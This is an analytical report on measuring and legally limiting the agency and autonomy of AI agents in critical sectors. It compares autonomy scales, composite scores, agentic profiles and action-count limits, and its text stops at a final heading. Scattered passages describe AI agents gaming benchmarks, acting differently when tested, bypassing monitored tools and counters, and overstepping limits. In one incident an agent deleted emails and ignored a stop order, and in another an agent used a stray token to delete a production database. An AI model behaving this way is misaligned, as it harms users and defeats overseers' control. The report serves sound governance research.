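# Measuring the agency of AI systems and limiting it in critical sectors

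## What agency and autonomy mean, and how they have been graded

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools or machines. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent can search the web, run code, send an email or, if connected to the right equipment, open a valve. Some researchers want regulators to measure how independently such systems act and to keep those above a set level out of critical sectors such as energy, finance, defence and health care, whose failure would endanger life, security or the economy.

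The properties usually proposed for measurement are agency and autonomy. Agency is how far a system pursues goals by its own choice of means and affects the world in doing so, and autonomy is how far it operates without human involvement. Engineers have graded machines on similar scales since the 1970s, first for undersea robots and later for cars, and the car scale already determines which vehicles need a permit under road law.

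### How an agent works

The term "AI agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes them as systems in which language models direct their own processes and tool use. The underlying technology is much the same, but OpenAI's definition depends on the absence of a person, while Anthropic's depends on who chooses the next step.

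Suppose an engineer at a water company asks an agent to review the research on corrosion in cast-iron pipes. The orchestration code, which is the software around the model, sends the model the request and a list of tools, such as a web search, a page reader and a way to write files. The model can only read and produce text, so it cannot run a search itself. Instead it writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs, such as a search for "cast iron pipe corrosion rate". The orchestration code runs the search, adds the results to the text so far and calls the model again. The model then writes a call to open one of the papers. That paper cites an older survey, so the next call is a search for the survey. After perhaps forty rounds, the model writes the review to a file and produces a closing message with no tool call, which the code treats as the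 end of the job.

A developer can also write the orchestration code to stop the loop early, after a fixed number of steps, or to pause it before certain calls until a person approves them. A few lines of that code may affect the agent's independence as much as anything inside the model.

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) illustrates an increase in agency by comparing two ways to do a literature review. With a search engine, the user types every query, chooses which results to read and compiles the notes. With a more agentic system, the user supplies a topic and no longer needs to say which papers are relevant, and may no longer be able to.

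### Agency, autonomy and capability

Many factory robots work for long stretches with no operator. Chan and colleagues call them highly autonomous but say they have no agency, because the robots stay inside the factory and their actions affect only the product they are making. On their account, agency increases with four characteristics. One is the freedom to reach a goal without being told how, which a welding arm has very little of.

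*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades autonomy by the role left to the user, and gives two software examples of how autonomy differs from agency. In the first, an agent whose only tool is a calculator runs all day in the background of an application, processing large volumes of sums unsupervised. Its autonomy is high, but its agency is low because it can do so little. The second agent has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback, so it has more agency and less autonomy than the first.

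Capability is separate from both agency and autonomy. It is the difficulty of the tasks a system can complete, regardless of how it is supervised. Feng and colleagues point out that a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and that a weak one can safely be left alone with a simple, well-defined job. A rule-maker can therefore lower agency by taking away tools, or lower autonomy by adding approval steps, without making the model less capable. Because the model itself is unchanged, a developer can undo either restriction without training a new one.

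Authors use "agency" and "autonomy" in different ways. Chan and colleagues and Feng and colleagues both start from a definition of autonomy common in robotics, the ability to operate "without a human operator for a protracted period of time". For Chan and colleagues, autonomy corresponds most closely to one ingredient of agency, the directness of a system's effect on the world, but they find that the word combines things they would rather keep separate. Feng and colleagues treat agency and autonomy as two distinct properties that can be adjusted, while noting that earlier writers often used the terms interchangeably. Lassiter and Bent make autonomy one of five dimensions of "agenticness". In their well-known AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig say that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own perception and learning. By that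 standard, a robot that repeats a fixed program for a year without a human operator has almost no autonomy.

Feng and colleagues adopt a definition of autonomy based on the user's involvement, but the user may be another AI system. An agent that checked every step with a supervising program would therefore score low on autonomy even if no person ever looked at its work. A law built on this definition would have to specify human involvement, or supervision by another AI system would count.

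### Ten levels for an operator and a computer

The older of the two scales comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The practical problem was how to divide the work between an operator at the surface and a computer. In the condensed form that later writers use, the ten levels run as follows:

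1. The person does everything, with no help from the computer.
2. The computer lists the options.
3. The computer cuts the list down to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and always reports afterwards.
8. The computer acts and reports only on request.
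9. The computer acts and reports only if its own program selects the event for reporting.
10. The computer decides and acts, and ignores the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 deserves the most attention, because level 6 is the first at which the action goes ahead even if the operator has fallen asleep. Rules that require human approval, often called "human in the loop" rules, set the limit at level 5.

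The scale has had critics for decades, including Sheridan. In 2000 he, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens split automation into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), so that a system could be highly automated in the early stages and barely automated in the last. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman goes further in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He objects that a single scale from human control to computer control implies that more of one means less of the other. He proposes putting the two on separate axes, with designers aiming for high levels of both. A home thermostat, for example, runs unattended for months, but its owner can overrule it at any moment.

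The ten levels are hard to apply to AI agents because they describe a single decision, and an agent makes hundreds. The agent reviewing pipe corrosion might run its searches at level 8 but need approval, at level 5, before emailing anyone outside the company. An average of the two levels would not describe either action accurately. For safety, the useful figure is probably the level that applies to the most dangerous action the agent can take.

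### Six levels for cars

SAE International, an engineering standards body, first issued its scale for driving automation in 2014. The current version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), is usually called by its number, J3016. The level of a driving feature depends on who drives, who takes over when something fails, and where the feature can operate.

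Driving here means the "dynamic driving task" in J3016, which includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and choosing when to change lanes, but not choosing the destination. The "fallback" means taking over after a failure, either by driving on or by bringing the car to a safe stop. A feature's "operational design domain" is the set of conditions its makers designed it for, such as motorways in dry weather below a certain speed.

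| Level | Who drives | Who takes over on failure | Where it operates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Person | Person | Does not apply |
| 1, driver assistance | Person, while the system either steers or controls speed | Person | Limited conditions |
| 2, partial | System steers and controls speed; person watches the road | Person | Limited conditions |
| 3, conditional | System | Person, when the system requests it | Limited conditions |
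| 4, high | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5, full | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* describes an everyday Level 2 feature, a traffic-jam assistant that keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead while the driver watches the road. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, notes that Waymo's driverless taxis are the familiar example of Level 4. Levels 4 and 5 differ only in the last column.

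A J3016 level applies to the feature running at the time, so the same car can be at Level 2 on one street and Level 0 on the next. The level depends on the roles the designers gave the person and the system, regardless of what either does. If a driver stops watching the road with cruise control on, they are still the driver and the car remains at Level 1. The levels therefore describe how responsibility is assigned and do not measure how well the person or system drives.

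California uses these levels to decide which vehicles need a permit. The state Department of Motor Vehicles' regulation *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* bars manufacturers from deploying an autonomous vehicle on any public road until the department has approved a permit. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines such a vehicle by reference to Levels 3, 4 and 5 of J3016, so a car whose features stop at Level 2 doesn't need this permit.

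The automation level determines which manufacturers must apply, but approval depends on other evidence. The maker of an ordinary car must certify at least 50,000 miles of autonomous testing on public roads and describe its safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Some of the required data varies with the level. Applicants at Level 3 report failures that stopped the system from driving reliably, and applicants at Levels 4 and 5 report vehicles that became immobilised. This difference follows from the fallback column, because a person must take over when a Level 3 system fails, whereas a Level 4 failure can leave a car stationary in the road. The California DMV can also restrict a manufacturer's fleet by size, location, speed or weather, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize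 Trucks and Transit*.

### What a legal limit needs from a measure

Researchers can work with a rough score, but a regulator who uses one to keep a product out of a power station has to justify that decision to a company with money at stake, possibly in court. A measure suitable for this use has to pass five tests. J3016, which is already used in law, gives an idea of how hard they are to pass.

The measure has to give higher scores to systems that can do more harm. Autonomy alone does not meet this requirement, since the calculator agent would score near the top without endangering anyone. J3016 meets this requirement only in part. A Level 3 feature that works at crawling pace in traffic jams may well be safer than a Level 2 feature used at motorway speed by a bored driver, which is presumably why California also asks for test miles and a safety case.

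Different assessors must reach the same result. If one inspector scores an agent 3 and another scores it 5, the limit placed on that agent depends on who inspected it. Having several people score the same systems separately shows how often they agree, after allowing for chance. Vague terms make agreement unlikely. Lassiter and Bent say research is hard to reproduce partly because "agent" is loosely defined, so people test quite different systems under one name.

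It must also resist gaming, as the car industry shows. Huang (2026) reports in *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model* that carmakers are concentrating on "Level 2+" systems, which mimic Level 3 performance. J3016 has no Level 2+. Such a car needs no permit under California's rules as long as its design leaves the driver responsible for watching the road, even if it drives much like a car that does need one. This can happen without cheating, because carmakers benefit from designs that fall just below a legal threshold. AI agents can also distort their own scores. Lassiter and Bent describe agents that raise their benchmark results by exploiting shortcuts that evaluators seldom detect or penalise, and an agent that lowered its autonomy score this way would be a worse problem.

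An outsider has to be able to check a system's level, which is hard when the level rests on design intent, because the manufacturer knows the intent best. Texas relies largely on the applicant's own statement. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, a company needs authorisation to run Level 4 or 5 vehicles commercially without a human driver, a requirement that became enforceable on May 28, 2026, according to the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. The company or the manufacturer states in writing that the vehicles meet the conditions, and the department must grant approval once it verifies that the application follows the rules. The department can intervene later if a vehicle on the road endangers the public. California has more discretion at the start. Its officials may consider demonstrations, other regulators' reports and even the news media when deciding whether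 a vehicle counts as autonomous, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. Checking an AI agent could require access to its code, logs or model internals, all of which the developer usually controls.

Finally, someone has to be able to defend the threshold. J3016's line between Levels 2 and 3 is easy to explain, because Level 3 is where a person no longer has to watch the road. The step from approval to veto on Sheridan and Verplank's scale is just as clear. A continuous score has no natural break, and Chan and colleagues deliberately treat agency as a matter of degree. That is probably the right description of AI agents, but a regulator who bans everything above 0.6 would have to explain why a system scoring 0.59 is different enough to allow. Speed limits are open to the same objection but can still be defended, partly because speed is easy to measure and decades of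 crash records connect it to deaths. There is no such record for AI agents yet.

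## The 2023 proposal for a threshold of agency

In two sentences near the end of their 2023 paper, Chan and colleagues suggest that it might be "collectively beneficial" to agree on a threshold of agency. Regulators could then forbid any AI system above it in consequential sectors such as energy, the military, finance, health care and criminal justice. They do not give a number for the threshold or say who would score a system or how.

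The proposal appears between two other ideas, limits on the computing power that developers may use and a regulator that would examine algorithms before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration examines drugs. Chan and colleagues cite as a precedent researchers' opposition to using deep learning to predict who is a criminal. Those researchers objected to the use itself, regardless of how agentic the software was, and the EU's AI Act also relies largely on a list of high-risk uses. A threshold of agency would instead depend on the system, so a hospital could be allowed to use one system but not another for the same job.

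The list of sectors is as vague as the threshold. "Health care," for example, covers both robotic surgery and appointment reminders, and Chan and colleagues do not distinguish between them.

### Four characteristics

The table lists the four characteristics that Chan and colleagues associate with greater agency and shows how each applies to their comparison of a search engine with an automatic literature review.

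| Characteristic | Meaning | Search engine | Automatic literature review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | How far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it | The user types every query | The user gives a topic; the system picks the queries and papers |
| Directness of impact | How far its actions affect the world with no person in between | The user decides what goes into the notes | The system writes the document |
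| Goal-directedness | How far it acts as if its designers built it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective | It ranks pages for one query | It works towards a finished review, perhaps one that readers will rate highly |
| Long-term planning | How far its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions reach far ahead | It handles each query separately | It chooses later searches in the light of earlier papers |

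Underspecification and long-term planning rise sharply, but directness rises less because the result is still a document for someone to read. Directness would rise much further if the same system could change a patient's prescription based on what it found. Goal-directedness is the hardest to judge, since a search engine may already rank pages to maximise something measurable, such as clicks.

Chan and colleagues say that the characteristics increase agency "particularly in combination", but give no rule for combining them. They also warn that agency can emerge without anyone designing it. For example, adding "let's think step-by-step" to a request greatly improved language models' multi-step reasoning. A developer's stated intent, which determines a car's level under J3016, would therefore be poor evidence of an AI system's agency.

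### Reasons for a bar

Penalising a company after an accident is a poor way to regulate harms that build up slowly from many small decisions. Chan and colleagues point to evidence that one rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher housing costs across the United States, although no single rent decision would have looked serious. They also discuss recommendation systems that learn to maximise a long-run measure such as engagement, which gives the systems an incentive to change what users want if that raises the measure.

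These examples support early scrutiny better than they support the proposed limit. Housing and social media are not among the five sectors, and Chan and colleagues concede that many of the harms linked to social media do not involve algorithms with long time horizons. A low-agency system with millions of users can do slow, widespread damage while staying below any plausible threshold.

The argument about collective control fits the proposal more closely. A government might hand tax policy to an AI system in a single decision, but people could also lose control gradually as separate organisations each delegate one more function. Agentic systems need less human labour, so every organisation has a reason to delegate, and none contributes enough to the overall risk to hold back on its own. A rule that binds all of them would remove the competitive pressure. Waiting may also make the problem harder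 to correct, because an inspector who examines one decision cannot easily reconstruct the long plan it belonged to, and nobody would then be able to explain to citizens the decisions that govern them.

The remaining argument concerns reward hacking, in which a system achieves a high score in a way its designers did not intend. The standard example is an AI system that learned to collect more points in the boat-racing video game CoastRunners by driving in circles than by finishing the race. In a hospital, a system meant to shorten stays might do so by discharging patients too early. Chan and colleagues name finance, health care and law as fields where the results could be extremely bad. They connect reward hacking with goal-directedness but also report that it can increase abruptly with a model's size or training time, because a more capable model is better at finding loopholes. Limiting agency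 alone would therefore not address that part of the risk.

### Whether talk of agency excuses people

Some critics call AI agency a myth that hides the people who build and profit from these systems, and that lets companies blame the machine for harm. Chan and colleagues agree that companies, developers and regulators must answer for the harm, but deny that calling a system an agent excuses them. An employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee hurts someone, even though the employee is an agent. They add that people who rule out machine agency in principle will not notice when they are handing over their own agency. Chan and colleagues also cite a survey by Sullivan and Fosso Wamba about fictional AI robots, in which respondents tended to hold the developers morally responsible.

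California has since put a similar position into law. A defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the privacy organisation EPIC. According to the summary in AGORA's *California AB 316*, defendants can still bring evidence about causation and foreseeability. A threshold might therefore give companies a new excuse, because they could cite a passing score as evidence that they had no reason to expect the harm.

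### From four characteristics to one number

A threshold needs a single quantity, so someone has to combine the four characteristics. The obvious method is a weighted average:

S = w₁U + w₂D + w₃G + w₄P

U, D, G and P are scores from 0 to 10 for underspecification, directness, goal-directedness and planning, and the weights add up to 1.

Consider two invented systems. A grid controller switches equipment at electricity substations within milliseconds, with no person involved, but follows detailed instructions and looks only seconds ahead. A pension planner receives a one-line goal and works out a thirty-year investment strategy, but a person reviews every trade. Suppose the assessors agree on all the scores:

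| System | Underspecification | Directness | Goal-directedness | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid controller | 2 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Pension planner | 8 | 1 | 6 | 9 |

With a threshold of 5.5, the result depends on the rule for combining the scores:

| Rule | Grid controller | Pension planner | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 5.0 | 6.0 | Planner |
| Half the weight on directness, the rest shared equally | 6.3 | 4.3 | Controller |
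| Geometric mean | 3.5 | 4.6 | Neither |
| Highest single score | 9 | 9 | Both |

The ranking reverses once directness has more than a third of the total weight, if the other three characteristics share the rest equally. Moving the threshold cannot fix this, because the two weightings put different systems first. No choice of weights is neutral. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide for statisticians who rank countries, describes weights as "essentially value judgements" and points out that equal weights are still weights. It also warns of double counting when two indicators overlap. Underspecification and planning probably overlap, since a system that can plan for itself needs fewer instructions. Equal weights would then give half the total weight to something close to a single property.

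Averaging also lets a low score cancel a high one. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (Da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two countries, one scoring 0.5 on both of two indicators and the other scoring 1 and 0. Both average 0.5. Statisticians often use the geometric mean instead (for four scores, the fourth root of their product), because it gives the second country a lower score. This would have the wrong effect when measuring agency, because a lower score means fewer restrictions, so the geometric mean would favour a system that is extreme in one respect.

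Companies would have strong reason to argue over the formula. *Rank-optimal weighting* (2016) sets out how to find the weights that rank a chosen country as high as possible in the OECD's Better Life Index, and a developer would look for the weights that give its product the lowest score. Developers could also change the product. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues observe that when an index becomes a target, the response that takes the least effort is to improve whichever dimension is easiest. The pension planner's developer could supply a page of standing instructions, which would cut the underspecification score from 8 to 5 and bring the equal-weights score down to 5.25. The planner would then pass, although its thirty-year strategy and its reviewer would not have changed.

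Even the list of characteristics is open to dispute, and leaving one out gives it a weight of zero. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* uses five dimensions, including the ability to act for reasons, and *Agency from a causal perspective* discusses eight.

### Agentic profiles

One alternative is to keep the scores separate. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade a system on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and call the four scores together an agentic profile. Their autonomy scale adapts the one used for self-driving cars.

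| Level | What the system does | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0, none | Acts only as the principal dictates | Controls everything |
| A.1, restricted | Performs a single automated task | Directly oversees all other tasks |
| A.2, partial | Performs a range of automated tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take over at any time |
| A.3, intermediate | Performs most tasks independently | Gives input on critical decisions |
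| A.4, high | Performs all tasks in certain circumstances | Keeps oversight for when those circumstances do not hold |
| A.5, full | Performs all tasks | Has no oversight or control |

Efficacy is the system's power to affect its surroundings. Its level, from E.0 to E.5, depends on how much the system can change and on whether it acts in a simulation, through people or on physical objects. Goal complexity runs from no goal (GC.0), through a single goal that the system pursues fairly directly (GC.1), to the ability to generate its own goals without limit (GC.5). Generality runs from no ability in any domain (G.0), through one specific task (G.1), to every cognitive task that humans perform (G.5).

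Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade four systems in this way. One is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Two are language models from 2022 and 2024, so their grades are of little use for judging current products.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
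| Waymo car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

AlphaGo has the same autonomy as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, and more than ChatGPT-3.5. An autonomy threshold at A.3 would therefore exclude AlphaGo and admit ChatGPT-3.5. Nobody needs to worry about AlphaGo, though, because its efficacy is E.1, meaning it can affect only the game.

The efficacy scale has a gap that matters for finance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define the middle of its three kinds of environment as one where the system can influence the outside world only through people. They place Claude 3.5 Sonnet mainly in this kind, but note that it can also act more directly through other software. An agent that transfers money through a bank's software needs no human intermediary and touches no physical object, so it fits none of the three kinds. A regulator would need to add a category for real but purely digital effects.

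### What a regulator gains and loses

The main benefit is that each grade can guide a different decision. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest periodic review for a system at A.1, and continuous monitoring with a way to override the system at A.4. Efficacy determines how demanding the safety requirements should be. Goal complexity affects how anyone can check the system's work. An assessor can compare a document summary with one written by a person, but has no comparable reference for a long plan full of trade-offs. Generality helps to show whether rules for one sector are enough. A profile also makes it possible to set different limits for different sectors. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) develops this idea with ceilings enforced through the model's internals.

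A regulator that rates agency on four dimensions loses a simple ranking of systems. The Waymo car has more autonomy and efficacy than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but less generality, so neither is more agentic overall. Adding up the levels, which gives the car 14 and Claude 13, doesn't produce a valid ranking because the levels are only ordered labels, and there is no evidence that a step in generality equals a step in efficacy. Assessors can also disagree on each of the four scales, and if each scale has its own limit, the regulator has four limits to defend. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that reliable metrics for the four dimensions do not yet exist.

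A legal limit must either permit or bar a system, so a regulator still has to decide how to combine the scores. If a rule bars only systems that reach level 3 on every dimension, it excludes Claude 3.5 Sonnet but permits the self-driving car, even though the car weighs two tonnes and drives in traffic. If reaching level 3 on one dimension is enough, the rule excludes all four systems, including AlphaGo. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) uses the "every dimension" rule to select the 30 agents in its catalogue. It requires at least intermediate autonomy, together with minimum levels of goal complexity, interaction with the environment and generality. That is sensible for a catalogue of general-purpose agents, but as a safety rule it would miss dangerous specialised systems.

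A better rule would probably limit combinations of autonomy and agency. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, rate the two on separate five-level scales and define agency as what a system can perceive and affect. They consider high autonomy workable, even under strict compliance rules, for an agent that can only read outside sources. They also consider an agent that can make payments or submit final documents workable if a person triggers each step. They see the greatest barriers where both levels are high. A regulator could express this rule as a grid of permitted pairs, without weights, though someone would still have to justify where the permitted area ends.

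Profiles also go out of date. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that new tools, memory or a new setting can change an agent's profile even if the underlying model stays the same, and they leave open when an altered agent counts as a different one. A bank could connect an approved agent to its payment system in an afternoon, so the rules would have to specify which changes require a new assessment before the agent is used again.

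## Limiting the number of actions taken without a human

Regulators could count an agent's actions instead of using weights or profiles. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes an autonomy limit, the largest number of consecutive actions an agent may take before a person has to intervene. Osogami is concerned with human extinction and irreversible global catastrophes rather than the slower harms that Chan and colleagues describe, but a regulator could apply the same kind of limit to an agent in a power station.

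Developers can recognise and remove a single harmful action, and a few harmless actions in a row are not very different from one. But nobody can be confident that thousands or millions of actions are harmless when a system has chosen them together to achieve a goal.

### Why not measure computing power

Some laws already use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a sign of risk. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Osogami accepts that this measure works fairly well for ordinary language models, because they share a basic design and improve predictably with scale. Their training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives about 4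 × 10²⁵ operations.

Agents gain much of their ability after training. An agent can explore many plans before choosing one, so two agents built on the same model can differ greatly in how well they plan. New techniques can also produce the same ability with less training.

The obvious fix is to measure inference compute, the computing power a model uses while it runs. Osogami has four main objections:

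- Researchers know much less about how ability grows with inference compute, and the relationship varies with the task and the model.
- Several people can run copies of one agent without knowing about each other. If the agent searches partly at random, more copies mean a greater chance that one finds a dangerous loophole, even though each run is small.
- A run has no clear beginning or end, because an agent can save its results for a later run or for another agent.
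- An agent can retrain its model on a plan that worked. It can then produce in one step what previously took a long search, so its measured compute falls while its ability stays the same.

These are good reasons not to rely on compute alone, and Osogami would keep training compute as one part of a wider set of rules. But the objections about copies and unclear runs also apply to a count of actions.

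### The rule, step by step

Osogami calls an action sequence "acceptable" if it carries low existential risk and "strongly acceptable" if the risk is very low. The rule then works as follows:

1. The developer lists the actions the agent may take, leaving out any that could cause a catastrophe alone, such as launching a nuclear weapon.
2. The developer decides which actions count towards the length. Osogami suggests counting those that affect the outside world, such as calls to other software, and ignoring internal steps such as generating a single token.
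3. The developer gathers evidence that all sequences of up to T − 1 actions are strongly acceptable.
4. The regulator treats sequences of T actions as acceptable, and the agent may take T in a row before a person intervenes.
5. If the agent works at that length for long enough without trouble, sequences of T become strongly acceptable, and the regulator can consider T + 1.

The gap between "low" and "very low" prevents anyone from arguing that because ten steps are safe, eleven are, and so on up to a million. Evidence about T − 1 steps justifies only one more step, and the next increase needs new evidence.

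Osogami also gives a mathematical version. Let g(z) be the unknown danger of a sequence z, which is acceptable when g(z) is zero or less. Suppose danger can't rise faster than the distance d between two sequences:

g(z) ≤ g(z₀) + d(z, z₀)

If a known sequence z₀ has a safety margin of ε, so that g(z₀) ≤ −ε, then any sequence within a distance ε of z₀ is acceptable.

This assumption works if distance reflects what the sequences contain, but it fails if distance is only the difference in length. Two sequences of ten actions would then be at distance zero, so under the assumption ten web searches would be as dangerous as ten bank transfers. Osogami acknowledges that a longer sequence is not always more dangerous, and claims only that the number of dangerous sequences grows with length. The case for limiting the number of actions therefore depends on two simpler assumptions that he also states.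 The first is that no permitted action causes a catastrophe when the world is in a safe state, and the second is that a sequence of N − 1 actions leaves the world in a safe state. He says empirical studies would have to verify both.

Osogami does not recommend a number for T. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 one action at a time, with a month of trouble-free use for each increase, would take more than 82 years. He wants autonomy to expand slowly, but a regulator could choose larger increments. His parallel example for training compute allows a tenfold increase.

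### Why the rule ignores the state of the environment

Safety researchers usually judge an action together with the state of the environment. Opening a valve may be harmless on most days but deadly while a crew is repairing the pipe. Osogami leaves the state out because an agent in the open world sees only a small part of it, and nobody knows which signs would warn of a global catastrophe. Actions are easier to define and record than states. The rule therefore requires a sequence of actions to be safe from any starting state that would normally occur without the agent.

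That requirement is strict, but Osogami argues that the starting state may matter less in practice because its influence fades after enough steps in some mathematical models. He concedes that real environments rarely behave like those models.

The argument is also weaker in a critical sector. Grid operators constantly measure voltage and power flow and know which readings are dangerous. A limit that ignored this information would allow as many switching operations during a storm as on a calm night. It would make more sense to lower the limit when conditions on the grid deteriorate.

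### Action graphs

Suppose one agent takes six actions and passes its results to two others, which take five each. Every agent stays below a limit of ten, but together they have taken 16 actions. Osogami would record their joint work as an action graph, which shows all the actions and how they depend on one another. The same rule then applies to the graph's size, so a graph of N actions is acceptable if all graphs of N − 1 actions are strongly acceptable.

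A central controller can keep this count for the agents it manages. Agents without a controller would have to report their actions to one another. If agents from different companies unknowingly contribute to the same result, nobody has the full graph. Osogami says he has no solution for this case.

### What developers would file

Osogami suggests that the developer of an agent or the company deploying it submit three items before a regulator decides whether to allow the agent. The table's example is an invented agent that plans pipe repairs for a water company.

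| Item | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action space | The actions the agent may take on its own | Read sensors, search maintenance records, draft work orders; no control of valves |
| Autonomy limit | The longest permitted sequence, and how to count it | Ten calls to other software, then an engineer reviews the work |
| Safety evidence | Past performance and tests of shorter sequences | Logs and test results for runs of up to nine calls |

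Different types of agent would have different limits. Because developers define both the actions and the count, they have to list everything their agent can do, which Osogami considers an advantage. If the list is too open-ended to check, the agent is not ready for deployment. But a developer could define "pay this month's invoices" as one action. Without a standard definition of an action, a limit of ten would allow agents to do more at some companies than at others.

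To enforce the limit, Osogami suggests building it into the agent's objective and having the agent track its own actions and shut down when it reaches the limit. Developers who evaded the rule would face legal penalties.

Relying on the agent to stop itself is risky. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the agent OpenClaw to her email and told it to suggest deletions but wait for her approval. The agent apparently lost this instruction when it condensed her large inbox to fit the model's working memory. It began deleting messages and continued after she told it to stop, so she had to run to her computer.

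A counter in the orchestration code can limit an agent's actions without relying on the model's memory. The code in freeCodeCamp's tutorial *How to Build a Production Safe Agent Loop* allows five calls to the model and stops the loop at the sixth until a person steps in.

### What a clean test proves

An agent with 20 possible actions has 20¹⁰ (about 1.0 × 10¹³) possible sequences of ten steps and 20¹¹ (about 2.0 × 10¹⁴) of eleven. A computer checking a million sequences a second would need about four months to check the ten-step sequences and six and a half years for the eleven-step ones. The real numbers are far larger, because an action such as a web search can have countless inputs. Osogami's rule refers to all sequences of a given length, but developers can test only a sample.

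A developer that completes 3,000 independent runs without a failure can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. If the rate were 0.1 per cent, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. An agent that does 1,000 jobs a day could still fail almost daily. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure.

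The result also applies only to runs like those tested. If the 3,000 runs are small variations on 30 tasks, they are not independent and provide much weaker evidence. A new tool or an attacker's instructions could lead the agent into sequences of actions that were not in the sample. Short runs may be a poor guide even to the start of long ones, because an agent allowed 1,000 steps might spend its first ten preparing for something that an agent limited to ten would have no reason to attempt.

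A more serious problem, which Osogami himself raises, is that an advanced agent may recognise a test and behave well until deployment, or even until a particular date. That would undermine the safety evidence his rule needs, and he does not explain how a regulator could detect this behaviour. A short limit would at least give people regular chances to look at the work.

### Scripts, splitting and single actions

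An agent that can write code can put many operations into one script. Anthropic's developer guide *Programmatic tool calling* gives the example of checking 20 employees' expenses. The older method needs 20 separate rounds with the model, whereas one script can make all 20 lookups. When the agent uses a script, a counter of model calls, like freeCodeCamp's, would rise only slightly, but a counter at the tools would record 20. Anthropic counts each lookup separately towards its own usage limits.

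Osogami proposes choosing carefully which actions count. If every call to outside software counts, the script uses up 20 actions. This works only if the script cannot avoid the counter. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, warn that an agent could write its own function for sending email and bypass the monitored email tool. The design in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) addresses this by cutting off all the agent's network routes except its connection to the model and a gateway. Every action has to pass through the gateway, which can limit tool calls and changes within a given period.

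Splitting work across runs is harder to prevent. Action graphs cover agents that a company knows are working together, but an agent could stop at its tenth action and leave notes for a new copy, whose count starts at zero. Osogami raises the same objection to inference compute, that nobody can say where a run ends. A regulator could count the two runs as one graph, but would first need to know that the second agent had used the notes.

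Limiting the number of actions between human checks offers no protection if the first action does the damage. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the entire production database and backups of a small software company, PocketOS, with one call to its cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Osogami would keep sufficiently dangerous actions out of the action space. But SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) reports that the agent was meant to work in a practice environment and found an access token in an unrelated file. Its action space was therefore larger than intended. Losing a company's database is also far from an existential risk, so a sector regulator would have to exclude many more actions than Osogami's test does.

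Limits based on severity handle such cases more directly. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* lets an agent read from live systems freely, requires approval for changes and forbids deletions. *Recursive Governance* (2026) scores an agent partly by the severity of its declared tools, regardless of how often it calls them. This score would flag a deletion tool before the agent used it, but not a token the developer had forgotten. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which concerns agents that run computer networks, combines a cap on tool calls with caps on text, time and the estimated probability that a change breaks a rule.

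### Judging what a sequence contains

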